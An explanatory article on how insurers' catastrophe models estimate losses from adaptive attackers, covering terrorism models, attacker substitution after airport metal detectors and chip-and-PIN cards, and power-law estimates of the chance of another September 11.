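# Forecasting losses from attackers who adapt: terrorism models, cyber catastrophe models and AI-enabled attacks

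## How catastrophe models forecast loss, and what changes when the attacker reacts

A catastrophe model is a computer program that simulates many possible disasters, gives each one a yearly frequency and a loss, and adds up the results for a particular set of insured property. Insurers use these models to set prices, decide how much reinsurance (insurance for insurers) to buy, and check that they could survive a very bad year. The first models, in the late 1980s, dealt with natural hazards. The three main modelling companies released their first terrorism models in 2002, after the losses of September 11, according to the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter (2014). Models of cyberattacks came later, and researchers now use related methods to estimate the harm from attackers who use AI.

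Terrorists and hackers are adaptive attackers, which means that, unlike hurricanes, they observe defences and change their target, method or timing in response. This difference affects the event frequency part of a catastrophe model far more than the other parts.

### From simulated events to a loss curve

A car insurer can do without a catastrophe model because it sees thousands of accidents a year, and next year's will look much like last year's. Catastrophes are rare, and each one causes many insured losses at the same time, which is called an accumulation. Insurers learned how badly their own claims history could mislead them when Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in 1992. Modellers projected insured losses of as much as $13 billion, and insurers who relied on past claims did not believe the figure. Insured losses reached $15.5 billion, according to a primer in the minutes of the *Executive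 (EX) Committee and Plenary* (2025) of the NAIC, the association of American state insurance regulators. *Catastrophe Risk* (Clark, Manghnani and Chang, 2025), a chapter of the International Actuarial Association's handbook, reports that eleven insurers became insolvent because of the storm.

Clark and colleagues divide a catastrophe model into four parts. The event catalogue lists the simulated events, each with its physical features and yearly rate. For a hurricane, the features include the landfall point and peak wind speed; for a bombing, they include the location, type and size of the device. Intensity formulas calculate the force at each address, such as the wind speed or blast pressure. Damage functions estimate the share of the building's value lost to that force. The financial module then applies the terms of the insurance. For example, if a blast destroys 30% of a $10 million building,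 the damage is $3 million. If the policy has a $500,000 deductible and a $2 million limit, the deductible reduces the claim to $2.5 million and the limit caps the insurer's payment at $2 million.

The program repeats this for every event and every policy. Oasis LMF's *Modelling methodology*, the documentation of a widely available simulation engine, describes a typical run of 10,000 simulated years, each a version of one year under present conditions. The program then ranks the losses from largest to smallest to get the exceedance probability, which is the chance that losses in a year reach or pass a given amount. The exceedance curve, the model's main output, plots these probabilities against the size of the loss.

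A catalogue of three events is enough to show how the numbers behave.

| Event | Yearly rate | Loss | Rate × loss | Yearly rate of a loss this large or larger | Return period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | $1 billion | $20 million | 0.032 | about 31 years |
| B | 0.01 | $5 billion | $50 million | 0.012 | about 83 years |
| C | 0.002 | $50 billion | $100 million | 0.002 | 500 years |

The fourth column adds up to $170 million, which is the average annual loss, the sum over all events of yearly frequency times loss. An insurer that covered all three events would need at least that much premium each year to break even in the long run. The return period is the inverse of the exceedance probability. Events B and C both cause losses of $5 billion or more, and their rates add up to 0.012, so the return period for a loss that large is 1 divided by 0.012, or about 83 years. (Strictly, a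 rate is an expected number of events and not a probability, but at rates this low the two are almost equal.) A return period is only an average, as the NAIC primer warns. A 1-in-100-year loss can occur in two consecutive years, and it has about a 26% chance of occurring at least once in thirty years.

Event C accounts for $100 million of the $170 million average annual loss, although it would occur only about 20 times in 10,000 simulated years. American insurers and regulators mostly watch the 1-in-100 and 1-in-250-year losses, and European ones the 1-in-200-year loss. In this catalogue all three are $5 billion, so none of them reflects C. If C's true frequency is once in 200 years instead of the modelled once in 500, the average annual loss rises to $320 million and the 1-in-250-year loss jumps from $5 billion to $50 billion, with no change to any building, policy or damage function. An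 error in one small rate can therefore make an insurer badly wrong about its risk, even if the engineering in its model is excellent.

### Why storm records carry over and attack records do not

Modellers set the hurricane rates in their catalogues largely from records of past storms, kept by agencies such as the US National Hurricane Center, and use some judgement where the record is sparse. This works because the process that produced those storms still operates, though it can change over time. A warming climate can alter the rates, and some earthquake catalogues lower the chance of a second large earthquake on a fault that has just released its energy. Modellers can allow for these changes because neither the sea nor the fault responds to what people have built. Even so, Clark and colleagues caution that the 1-in-250-year end of the curve is uncertain for storms too.

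In their comparison of terrorism with natural hazards, much of the terrorism model is reasonably sound. Engineers understand the shock waves of bombs well, and a conventional bomb often destroys what it hits, which makes the damage function simple. Chemical, biological and nuclear attacks call for much more judgement. Hurricane modellers, by contrast, lack claims data for most of their thousands of damage functions and rely on expert opinion. The terrorism model's weakness is its catalogue, because there are tens of thousands of possible targets and little or no data on how likely an attack on any of them is.

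More years of data would help less than one might hope, partly because past attacks took place under old defences. The number of attacks reflects the locks, guards and screening of the time as much as the attackers' intentions. John Major, an actuary at Guy Carpenter, told Insurance Journal that "storms will not change course after you build a seawall", whereas a terrorist will change strategies, techniques and targets.

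The loss record also leaves out most of the plots that failed. *Quantifying U.S. Terrorism Risk*, a paper from the modelling company RMS, counts 30 major plots in the United States that led to terrorism convictions in the decade after September 11. A plot that the police stop produces a court file but no insurance claim. The omission matters because the number of attacks depends on interdiction, the discovery and stopping of plots before they succeed. If the police stop 18 of 20 plots, two attacks get through. If they stop 16, four do. The loss record then shows twice as many attacks even though the number of plotters hasn't changed, and someone who sees only the losses cannot tell whether attackers recruited more people or the police stopped a smaller share of plots.

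The third difficulty, which natural hazards do not pose, is that the attacker can read the forecast. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) imagine experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker sees the ranking, avoids the top two because the defender will have prepared for them, avoids the bottom two because they probably would not work, and carries out the one in the middle. The two attacks ranked most likely therefore have a probability of zero. A different attacker, unsure what will work, tries whichever attack the experts rate most likely to succeed. The experts' forecast then comes true whichever attack they name, so a random number generator would have done as well. In a reply to critics, *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox conclude that estimates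 of attack probabilities can be less accurate than random guesses if the adversary uses them to choose a target.

Attackers can react to a forecast without reading it. Commercial catastrophe models are proprietary, and few criminals probably study an insurer's exceedance curve. But if a forecast determines where guards are posted, anyone who can see the guards can infer much of the forecast.

Keeping everything secret would not fully solve the problem either, because the attacker can do his own research. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, both sides initially believe that attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can guard heavily against one attack, which cuts its deaths to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000. If the attacker knows no more than the defender,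 he picks B. Guarding heavily against B then saves 540,000 lives on average (60% of 900,000), against 480,000 for the split defence. If the attacker can instead find out beforehand whether B will work, there is a 60% chance that he goes ahead with it and a 40% chance that he tries A instead. Guarding heavily against B still saves 540,000 lives, but splitting the defence now saves 576,000, because it also reduces deaths when he switches to A. The probability that he chooses A is 0%, 30% or 40% depending on what he can investigate, and the defender may have no way of knowing which. Brown and Cox therefore advise choosing the defence whose worst expected loss across that range is smallest. They acknowledge that the example is simplified, and it shows only that the error is possible, not how large it is in practice.

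### A forecast that ignores substitution

Substitution occurs when a blocked attacker switches to another target or method. Suppose a company suffers ten attacks a year that cost $1 million each, or $10 million in all, and then installs a defence that blocks eight of them. A forecaster who relies on past attacks and ignores substitution would predict a loss of $2 million from the remaining two.

But the eight blocked attackers can try other methods. If 60% of them switch to one that the new defence does not stop and that costs the company $1.5 million per attack, they will carry out an average of 4.8 attacks a year, costing $7.2 million. Adding the $2 million from attacks that still get through the old way brings the loss to $9.2 million, more than four times the forecast. The defence stopped 80% of the attacks it was built to stop, as its makers promised, but it saved the company $800,000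 instead of $8 million.

The loss depends heavily on the share of attackers who switch. If 20% switch, it would be $4.4 million. At two-thirds it would be $10 million, the same as with no defence, and at 90% it would be $12.8 million, so the defence the company paid for would have increased its loss. In all these cases, a count of only the attacks by the old method would make the defence look like a large success.

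Forecasts of attacks also fail for reasons unrelated to adaptation. *Cyber Risk Accumulation* (Pain, 2023), a report for the Geneva Association, an insurers' organisation, describes two of these reasons, lack of data and new technology, alongside the way hackers respond to the latest security measures. Insurers have no long and consistent history of cyber losses, and a short history is little help in forecasting rare events, whatever their cause. A 25-year record, for example, has about a 95% chance of containing no 1-in-500-year event. Forecasts of natural disasters also suffer from missing data, and the 1994 Northridge earthquake in California happened on a fault that nobody had documented. New technology can raise losses even when attackers keep the same targets and routine. If a new tool doubles the share of their break-in attempts that succeed, losses double.

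These two problems ease with time, as data build up and forecasters can measure the new rate once a new tool has spread. Time helps less with adaptation, because the defence itself causes the change. Data from before a defence cannot show how many attackers will switch, and forecasters face the same question with the next defence. In real losses the causes mix, since a blocked attacker may well switch to the newest tool. The company in the example could easily blame technology for a wave of unfamiliar $1.5 million attacks that its own defence had set off. To separate the effects of technology and adaptation, a researcher has to find a defence introduced at a known time or only in some places, and look at what happened to the attacks it did not cover. Economists have done this for hijacking and card fraud.

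### Three places to get a frequency

Anyone who forecasts attacks still has to put a rate on each event. RMS calls attack frequency one of the most contentious parts of terrorism modelling and acknowledges that many risk managers think no model can estimate it, because they believe human actions are impossible to forecast. RMS, which sells such estimates, considers them both possible and necessary. They are necessary because any price an insurer sets for terrorism cover implies a frequency, whether or not the insurer has written one down.

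The rate can come from past events, from expert judgement or from a model of the attacker's choice. Past events give a base rate, which is how often an event has happened before, used as a first estimate of how often it will happen. Anyone can check a base rate, but it has all the faults of the record described above. In the substitution example, it would be right only if an earlier defence had caused similar switching and somebody had measured it.

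Expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities or quantities from experts and combining them, can account for things that have not happened yet. Experts may know that the second method exists and that attackers are discussing it. But they may not be able to tell 20% switching from 90%, and the company's loss in the example is $4.4 million at 20% and $12.8 million at 90%. Clark and colleagues report that terrorism modellers rely heavily on expert elicitation, mainly from counterterrorism specialists from government bodies.

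The third approach tries to derive how attackers switch between methods. The modeller specifies what the attacker wants, what resources each method takes and how likely it is to work, then calculates which one he would choose. If a defence makes one method harder, the model shifts attackers to the next best, so the 60% is calculated rather than guessed. Major (2002), in *Advanced Techniques for Modeling Terrorism Risk*, proposed doing this with game theory, the mathematics of strategy and conflict, and search theory, which wartime analysts had applied to military operations. He found that even a highly simplified model could offer insurers useful insights. He also considered access to terrorism expertise crucial, since someone still has to specify the attacker's goals.

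## Airport metal detectors and chip cards: attackers who switched method

Researchers have looked for substitution after two defences in particular: airport metal detectors and payment cards with chips.

### Hijackings after 1973

American airports introduced metal detectors in January 1973. The economist William Landes found in 1978 that far fewer hijackings followed, according to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*. Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990) compared the detectors with three later American policies, including stronger embassy security and the 1986 air raid on Libya, and judged the detectors the most successful.

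A fall in hijackings does not reveal what the would-be hijackers did next. To find out, Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, studied quarterly data on transnational terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988, sorted by method. They used a vector autoregression, which is a set of equations, one for each type of attack, where the number of attacks in a quarter depends on recent numbers of every type. They combined it with intervention analysis, which adds a term for each policy. With only two types of attack and one policy, the equation for hijackings would look like this:

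hijackings this quarter = a + b × (hijackings last quarter) + c × (kidnappings last quarter) + d × M + error

M is 0 before the metal detectors and 1 afterwards, so d measures their immediate effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that d is −6, b is 0.5 and c is zero. Hijackings are then 6 below the old level in the first quarter and 9 below it in the second, and they eventually settle at 12 below. Kidnappings have a separate equation with its own policy term. If that term is positive, kidnappings rose by more than their past pattern would predict when the detectors arrived, as we would expect if attackers substituted kidnappings for hijackings.

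Enders and Sandler found that metal detectors reduced hijackings, but that kidnappings, assassinations and barricade missions (in which attackers seize a building and hold hostages) increased. Fortifying embassies reduced barricade missions in the long run, but assassinations increased. Metal detectors also reduced incidents against diplomats, which they were not installed to prevent. Some methods are therefore complements, meaning that they rise and fall together, so a defence against one can also reduce another.

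The evidence is limited because two decades of quarterly data make a short series, and there was no comparison group of terrorists whom the detectors did not affect. The United States and Cuba also signed an agreement against hijacking in February 1973, within weeks of the detectors' arrival, which may explain some of the fall in hijackings. The model uses counts of incidents and does not track groups from one method to the next, so people who had never considered a hijacking could have committed the extra kidnappings.

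Later reviews offer stronger evidence that hijackings fell than that attackers switched to other methods. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime prevention practices, rates airport screening "Promising" for reducing hijackings, which is a narrower claim than reducing terrorism. Lum (2008) reviewed counterterrorism research and stressed that governments still needed to promote evaluations of whether their programmes work.

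An insurer could not calculate the extra loss from even a reliable count of the extra attacks, because an assassination and a hijacking do different amounts of harm. A US National Science Foundation article reports Sandler's conclusion that terrorists who bypassed hardened facilities and attacked people instead may have carried out fewer attacks but done more harm to people.

### British cards after chip and PIN

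Card fraud is easier to study because the losses are in money and banks record them every year. The magnetic stripe on an old card holds a verification code that never changes, so anyone who copies the stripe has a working card. A chip computes a new code for each payment, as Sullivan (2013) explains in *The U.S. Adoption of Computer-Chip Payment Cards*. A PIN makes a stolen card much harder to use. British banks began issuing chip cards in October 2003. By August 2006, customers were verifying 99.8% of chip transactions with a PIN, according to King (2012) in *Chip-and-PIN*.

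The new cards still had a stripe so that they would work in older machines. Criminals could still copy the stripe and use counterfeit cards in countries without chip terminals. The chip also did not protect purchases by internet, telephone or post, where the buyer gives only the card number. The industry calls these card-not-present or remote purchases.

The table gives the British industry's figures for both kinds of fraud. The 2003 and 2004 figures come from Pinsent Masons' *Card fraud in 2004 cost £504 million in UK* (2005), the 2005 figures from Sullivan, the 2006 to 2010 figures from PYMNTS's *Card fraud losses at lowest level since 2000* (2011), and the 2012 figures from *UK bank fraud up by 11% in 2012*, a post on Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by Cambridge security researchers.

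| Year | Counterfeit cards (£ million) | Remote purchases (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 110.6 | 122.1 |
| 2004 | 129.7 | 150.8 |
| 2005 | 97 | 183 |
| 2006 | 98.6 | 212.7 |
| 2007 | 144.3 | 290.5 |
| 2008 | 169.8 | 328.4 |
| 2009 | 80.9 | 266.4 |
| 2010 | 47.6 | 226.9 |
| 2012 | 42.1 | 245.8 |

With the new cards, total card fraud fell from £504 million in 2004 to £427 million in 2006, and counterfeit fraud fell by 24%. By 2008, however, the total had risen to a record £610 million. The PIN was still effective against fraud with lost or stolen cards and with cards intercepted in the post, which fell from £187 million in 2004 to £64 million in 2008. The increase came from types of fraud that the chip did not prevent.

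The counterfeit figures are better evidence of switching because online shopping cannot explain them. Total fraud losses abroad on British cards rose from £117 million in 2006 to £230 million in 2008, and King attributes much of the increase to counterfeits used in countries that still relied on magnetic stripes. As more European shops and cash machines adopted chips, counterfeit losses halved in a single year. By 2010 no European country was among the top five for fraud abroad on British cards, while the share in the United States, which still used stripes, had risen from 14% in 2005 to 23%.

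The rise in remote fraud is harder to interpret because people were also buying much more online. From 2001 to 2008, losses from remote fraud rose by 243% while the value of online shopping rose by 524%, according to MPA's *2008 fraud figures announced by APACS*, which reports figures from the UK payments association. Growth in shopping could therefore explain the whole increase, but the comparison is imperfect because the losses include telephone and mail orders and the sales do not.

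Another way to separate the causes is to extend the trend from before the chips were introduced. Remote fraud grew by about 16% a year from 2001 to 2004. At that pace it would have reached about £276 million in 2008, £52 million below the actual figure. At the faster pace of 2003 to 2004, it would have reached about £351 million, above the actual figure. So the chips may account for between none and about 30% of the £178 million rise after 2004, and the rest probably had other causes. Figures from France, which moved to the same chip standard at about the same time, suggest that the chips did contribute. King found that French losses from remote fraud grew faster than remote sales, while face-to-face losses fell by over 35% between 2004 and 2009.

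These figures allow a rough estimate of substitution in Britain. Between 2004 and 2008, losses from the types of fraud that the PIN blocked fell by £123 million. Losses from counterfeit fraud rose by £40 million, and those from remote fraud exceeded their earlier trend by between zero and £52 million. Between 33% and 75% of the blocked losses therefore reappeared as other fraud. But postal theft was unusually high in 2004 because the rollout itself put so many new cards in the post. Using the 2003 level of postal theft instead gives a range of 42% to 97%. Both ranges could be too high, since fraud might have kept growing without the PIN, which would mean that the PIN blocked more than £123 million. The industry had forecast total losses above £800 million by 2005 if it did nothing.

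The estimate also depends on the year. Losses from counterfeit, lost, stolen and intercepted cards were £217 million lower in 2010 than in 2004, while losses from remote fraud were only £76 million higher. Even if the chips caused all of that increase, it offset just 35% of the reduction. Sullivan credits the spread of chip terminals in Europe and of 3D Secure, a system that asks online buyers for a password. In surveys of British internet merchants, 25% accepted 3D Secure in 2007 and at least 59% in 2011.

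Light Blue Touchpaper suggests that part of the fall reflects how losses are counted. The industry's figures include the losses of banks and merchants but not those of customers whose banks refuse to refund them. When some banks introduced 3D Secure, they changed their terms to make customers liable for payments that had passed the check, so some fraud may have continued without appearing in the figures.

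The improvement did not last. Remote purchase fraud cost £423.5 million in 2025, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Fraudulent Activities and Sophisticated Scams Continue to Pose Serious Threat*. The article also describes criminals intercepting the one-time passcodes that banks send to confirm payments. The consumer organisation Which? reports that such checks deterred card fraudsters only briefly, and that cases reached a record 3.2 million in 2025.

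### The American switch

In October 2015, American card networks made shops without chip terminals liable for counterfeit fraud on chip cards. *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018) compares 2015 with 2016, using a Federal Reserve survey of the networks. Chip payments rose from 3.2% to 26.4% of in-person card spending. Counterfeit fraud fell from $3.05 billion to $2.62 billion and all in-person fraud from $3.68 billion to $2.91 billion, while remote fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion.

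The survey also recorded how much people spent, so the effect of growth in spending can be separated out. Remote fraud rose from 15.45 cents per $100 spent in 2015 to 18.71 cents in 2016. At the 2015 rate, remote fraud in 2016 would have been about $3.77 billion, so growth in remote spending accounts for roughly a third of the increase, and the higher fraud rate accounts for the other $0.80 billion. In-person fraud was $0.88 billion lower than it would have been at its 2015 rate. If the chips caused both changes, about 90% of the blocked losses reappeared as remote fraud within a year.

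Gerdes and colleagues warn that two years of data support only limited inferences, and Hayashi (2025), in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*, found a different pattern in a longer series for debit cards. On the networks that include Visa and Mastercard, the remote fraud rate rose from 14.3 to 16.9 cents per $100 in the two years before the change and by less than 2 cents in the two years after. On this evidence, the chips may have pushed little or no debit fraud online.

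Hayashi suggests that American criminals had less reason to switch methods, partly because the old ones still worked. *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025) describes how a criminal can damage a card's chip and put stolen data on its stripe, so that the terminal reads the stripe instead. Counterfeit debit fraud on these networks fell from 9.0 cents per $100 in 2015 to 6.6 in 2017, but by 2021 it was back at 9.1, compared with about 0.1 in Australia and France. Most American banks had also introduced chips without requiring a PIN on these networks, and fraud with lost or stolen cards almost tripled, from 1.6 to 4.5 cents. *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates* (Hayashi, 2026) reports a counterfeit rate of 8.0 cents for 2023, slightly below the level before chips were introduced.

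By 2015, American shops and banks had also adopted better tools against online fraud than their British counterparts had a decade earlier. As a result, the same chip technology moved much less fraud online in the United States than it had in Britain.

### How often crime moves

Criminologists call substitution "displacement", and they find less of it than the card figures might suggest. Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder to commit. They found displacement in 26% of the 574 observations that could show whether crime had moved, while in 27% crime also fell beyond the places or targets that the measure protected. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a systematic review of 43 studies of larger areas, also concluded that displacement was uncommon.

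The 26% is the proportion of observations with signs of displacement, not the proportion of crimes that moved, so a loss forecast cannot use it as the share of attackers who switch. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *About the Data Presented in Table 1* explains that two reviewers recorded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement, and advises readers to treat the numbers as a general guide.

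The two literatures probably differ partly because researchers look in different places. Most studies of displacement check whether crime has moved to nearby streets, and would miss a burglar who took up card fraud. National card statistics include losses by other methods and in other countries, so they capture more of the switching, but they also include growth in losses unrelated to switching.

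Offenders also differ in how easily they can switch. Someone who steals from unlocked cars may give up when owners lock them. A gang that has bought thousands of stolen card numbers can use them on a website the same day, at little extra cost. Substitution should be highest when attackers, like the gang, have tools or data that work elsewhere and an unguarded alternative is about as rewarding. It should be lower when the alternatives already have defences or the crime depended on a chance opportunity. Arrests also limit substitution because they leave fewer people to switch. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) draws the same distinction between defensive measures, which make attacks harder to carry out or less likely to succeed, and offensive ones, which aim to capture or kill attackers.

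For organised, profit-seeking attackers with an open alternative, the card data support a working range of about a third to nine-tenths of the blocked loss reappearing within a few years. The American debit figures show that the share can be close to zero when those conditions do not hold. In the earlier example, a company's new defence blocked $8 million of its $10 million yearly loss. Applying the range, the company would still lose between $4.7 million and $9.2 million a year, compared with $2 million in a forecast that ignores substitution. For terrorism, Enders and Sandler's results support the direction of the switch but do not provide a comparable range. If the new attacks are deadlier than the old ones, the harm that reappears could exceed the harm prevented.

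## Estimating the chance of another September 11 from past attacks

An attack on the scale of September 11 has happened once, so its base rate rests on a single event. In *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) therefore use data on thousands of smaller attacks. They look for a regular relation between how deadly attacks are and how rare they are, then extend it to attacks of September 11's size. The method requires no information about what terrorists want or how they choose targets.

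### A regular pattern in deaths per attack

The data come from the RAND-MIPT database, which records 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007. Only 994 of them killed ten or more people. The attack on New York killed 2,749, nearly six times as many as the next largest, a coordinated truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, in 2007.

Heights cluster around an average, so nobody is six times as tall as the second-tallest person. Deaths per attack have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are rare but much more common than they are for height. The simplest heavy-tailed pattern is a power law, in which multiplying the size of an attack by a given factor divides the frequency by the same amount, however large the attack. Clauset and Young, in *Scale Invariance in Global Terrorism*, had already found this pattern in attacks from 1968 to 2004, with very little change over that time.

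For attacks that kill at least ten people, called severe attacks below, the formula is:

share of severe attacks that kill at least x people = (x / 10)^−(α − 1)

The exponent, α, determines how quickly attacks become rarer as the death toll rises. Clauset and Woodard use an estimate of 2.4, which makes attacks ten times as deadly about 25 times as rare. Starting from 994 severe attacks, the formula predicts about 102 with more than 50 deaths and 39 with more than 100. In *Discussion of "Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events"*, a comment published with the paper, Reich and Porter (2013) report that the database contains 102 and 33, not counting September 11.

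### Fitting the tail

The power law describes only the larger attacks, so the method first finds the death toll above which it applies. For each possible threshold, the program fits a curve to the attacks above it and measures the widest gap between the curve and the data. It then chooses the threshold that gives the smallest gap. For these data, that threshold is ten deaths. A lower threshold would include small attacks that do not follow the power law, and a higher one would discard useful data.

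The program then finds the exponent that makes the observed death tolls most probable. In the simplest version, that exponent is 1 plus the inverse of the average of ln(deaths / threshold). For three attacks that killed 12, 20 and 50 people, with a threshold of 10 deaths, the logarithms are 0.18, 0.69 and 1.61. Their average is 0.83, so the exponent is about 2.2.

The estimated exponent is 2.4, with a margin of about 0.1 either way. Small errors in the exponent matter more at higher death tolls, and 2,749 deaths is 275 times the threshold. At 2.4, the chance that a severe attack kills at least 2,749 people is 275^−1.4, or about 1 in 2,600. Among 994 severe attacks, the expected number that large is 0.38, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^−0.38, or 32%. The table shows the same calculation for other exponents.

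| Exponent | Chance that a severe attack reaches 2,749 deaths | Expected number in 994 severe attacks | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 1 in 850 | 1.18 | 69% |
| 2.3 | 1 in 1,480 | 0.67 | 49% |
| 2.4 | 1 in 2,600 | 0.38 | 32% |
| 2.5 | 1 in 4,560 | 0.22 | 20% |
| 2.6 | 1 in 7,990 | 0.12 | 12% |

The stated margin alone therefore allows a range of 20% to 49%. Forecasts of cyber losses, which also have heavy tails, are similarly sensitive.

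### From one fit to a probability

To account for this uncertainty, Clauset and Woodard use bootstrapping, which treats the historical record as one of many that could have occurred. They draw attacks at random from the record until they have as many as the original. Each attack returns to the pool after it is drawn, so some appear several times and others not at all. They then refit the curve to the new record and calculate the chance of at least one attack with 2,749 or more deaths. They repeat this 10,000 times, take the average as their estimate, and use the spread of the results to get a 90% interval. They left September 11 itself out of the data to see whether an attack of that size would have been unsurprising given only the other attacks.

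With the threshold fixed at ten deaths, the estimate is 30% for the whole period from 1968 to 2007. When the program also re-estimates the threshold in each draw, the estimate is 35% and the interval is much wider. In about 15% of the draws, the threshold is four or five deaths and the exponent is near 2.2.

Besides the power law, Clauset and Woodard tried the log-normal and the stretched exponential, which can track a power law over the range of the data but eventually fall faster. They could not determine from statistical tests which of the three was right. The table gives the historical estimates, followed by forecasts for 2012 to 2021 at three assumed levels of terrorism.

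| Tail model | 1968–2007 (90% interval) | Forecast, 400 deadly attacks a year | Forecast, 2,000 a year | Forecast, 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, threshold re-estimated | 35% (18–67%) | – | – | – |
| Power law, threshold of 10 | 30% (20–41%) | 12% | 46% | 94% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% (12–27%) | 7% | 31% | 82% |
| Log-normal | 11% (6–17%) | 4% | 19% | 64% |

They conclude that the historical probability was between 11% and 35%, too high for September 11 to count as a statistical fluke. When they repeated the power-law analysis on the Global Terrorism Database, which defines terrorism more broadly, the estimate was 53%, with an interval of 12% to 85%.

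### How the forecasts for 2012 to 2021 fared

The lowest scenario assumed that attacks would return to their 1998 to 2002 numbers, the middle one that they would stay at the 2007 level, and the highest that they would rise fivefold from that level. The choice of scenario matters more than the choice of curve, as Mohler (2013) pointed out in another of the comments. His model, fitted to the Global Terrorism Database, predicted between 1,000 and 3,000 severe attacks over the decade, which he judged closest to the middle scenario.

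No attack between 2012 and 2021 killed as many as 2,749 people. The deadliest was probably the Islamic State's killing of captured cadets, soldiers and volunteers at Tikrit, Iraq, in June 2014. UNITAD, the United Nations team that investigated the group's crimes, puts the deaths at around 1,700. Human Rights Watch (2014), using photographs and satellite images, could establish only 560 to 770. In the middle scenario, a power law with an exponent of 2.4 would produce about 1.2 attacks with 1,700 or more deaths. Tikrit therefore fits the forecast if the higher figure is right and a massacre of captives in wartime counts as terrorism. Databases differ on which massacres to include, and the Global Terrorism Database lists a 1994 massacre of 1,180 Tutsi refugees in Rwanda that RAND-MIPT leaves out.

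There were also more attacks than the middle scenario assumed. START's *Global Terrorism Overview* (2020), from the University of Maryland centre that maintains the Global Terrorism Database, reports nearly 17,000 attacks in the peak year of 2014 and 8,473 in 2019. Between 1970 and 2007, 39% of the attacks in the database were deadly, and the same share would imply about 6,600 deadly attacks in 2014 and 3,300 in 2019. By 2021 the total had fallen to 5,226 attacks of all kinds, according to the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2022* (2022). If the decade averaged 4,000 deadly attacks a year, twice the middle scenario, the forecasts would rise to about 70% for the power law and 35% for the log-normal. These figures are rough, because part of the excess over the scenario may come from the database's broader definition.

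A decade without another September 11 is weak evidence against any of the curves. In the middle scenario, such a decade had a 54% chance under the power law and an 81% chance under the log-normal. Someone who began with equal confidence in both would now put about 60% on the log-normal, or about 69% if there were 4,000 deadly attacks a year. At the middle scenario's rate, it would take roughly five decades without such an attack for the probability of that outcome under the power law to fall below 5%, the usual threshold for doubting a model.

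Attacks with a hundred or more deaths provide a better test because there are more of them. Homeland Security Today's *Mass-Fatality Coordinated Attacks Worldwide and Terrorism in France* gives START figures for the number of days on which terrorists killed more than 100 people in a single country. There were 4.2 such days a year on average from 1978 to 2013, and 26 in 2014, about six times as many. The total number of attacks in 2014 was about six and a half times its average for 1970 to 2007. Large attacks increased by roughly the same factor as all attacks, as they should if the rate changes but the distribution of sizes does not. However, this is only one year, and a day's deaths can come from several attacks.

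### The dispute over the tail

A power law that fits attacks with 50 or 100 deaths may not hold at 2,749. Reich and Porter fitted a generalized Pareto distribution, a more flexible curve that can bend downwards and even stop at a maximum size. The historical chance of another attack as large as September 11 was 9% with a threshold of 10 deaths, 1% with a threshold of 50, and nearly zero with a threshold of 100. They compare the problem to rainfall in the southern United States, where ordinary thunderstorms are a poor guide to tropical storms, and ask whether 853 attacks with more than ten deaths are comparable to September 11. Of those 853, 88% killed 50 people or fewer.

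Mohler found a similar problem in attacks with explosives. When he allowed the curve to change slope at 80 deaths, the estimated chance that these attacks would have produced one as large as September 11 dropped from 37% to about 4%. He also calculated that a power law with an exponent of 2.4 implies a 1% chance that the deadliest of 994 severe attacks kills about 37,000 people or more, and he questioned whether knives or firearms could kill that many.

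The intervals may also be too narrow. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the bootstrap on artificial data for which they knew the true probability. In two of their six set-ups, the 90% intervals contained it only 64% and 71% of the time.

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in their *Rejoinder*, reply that raising the threshold shrinks the sample, so a flexible curve may fit accidents in the data, which a simple curve is less likely to do. They also prefer the power law because it was the only candidate with published explanations of how terrorism might produce it, though they acknowledge that these explanations are still disputed.

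Their concern about small samples is reasonable, since only 33 attacks lie above Reich and Porter's highest threshold. But a power law gives similar answers at every threshold partly because its shape doesn't allow the tail to bend, so that consistency is not evidence that real attacks follow a power law out to thousands of deaths. Given the comments, the historical probability could be anywhere from close to zero to about 35%, and the record of past attacks cannot narrow that range much further.

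### Stability and adaptation

All these estimates treat each attack's death toll as an independent draw from a single, unchanging distribution. Gill (2013) doubts this, noting that home-grown terrorism in Western Europe declined sharply after the demise of groups such as the Provisional IRA, while Chechen terrorism appeared after the Soviet collapse. Schoenberg (2013) adds that death tolls could follow something close to a power law whether or not the attacks are independent. White (2013) uses the assassinations of American presidents to show how assuming a stable rate can mislead. Three of the ten presidents between 1865 and 1901 were killed in office. A forecaster who extended that record in 1902 would have expected five more assassinations in the twentieth century, but there was only one.

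Clauset and Woodard think the assumption is reasonable for the whole world over decades, though they accept that it would be foolish to believe it in a strong sense. Their best evidence is that the number of deadly attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, mostly because of Iraq and Afghanistan, while the share that killed ten or more people stayed at around 8%. Some commercial models allow for change by giving older attacks less weight.

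The same evidence suggests why a global pattern might persist even as individual groups adapt. If hijackers turn to kidnapping after airports install metal detectors, their attacks move to another category but still count towards the total. In any year, some groups find a way round the defences while others are caught or give up. If the groups' fortunes are mostly independent, these changes largely cancel out. The forty-year record also covers stronger airport and embassy security, the spread of suicide attacks and the end of many terrorist organisations. Its frequencies therefore reflect both the defences and the attackers' responses, and the forecast assumes that both will continue to develop much as before.

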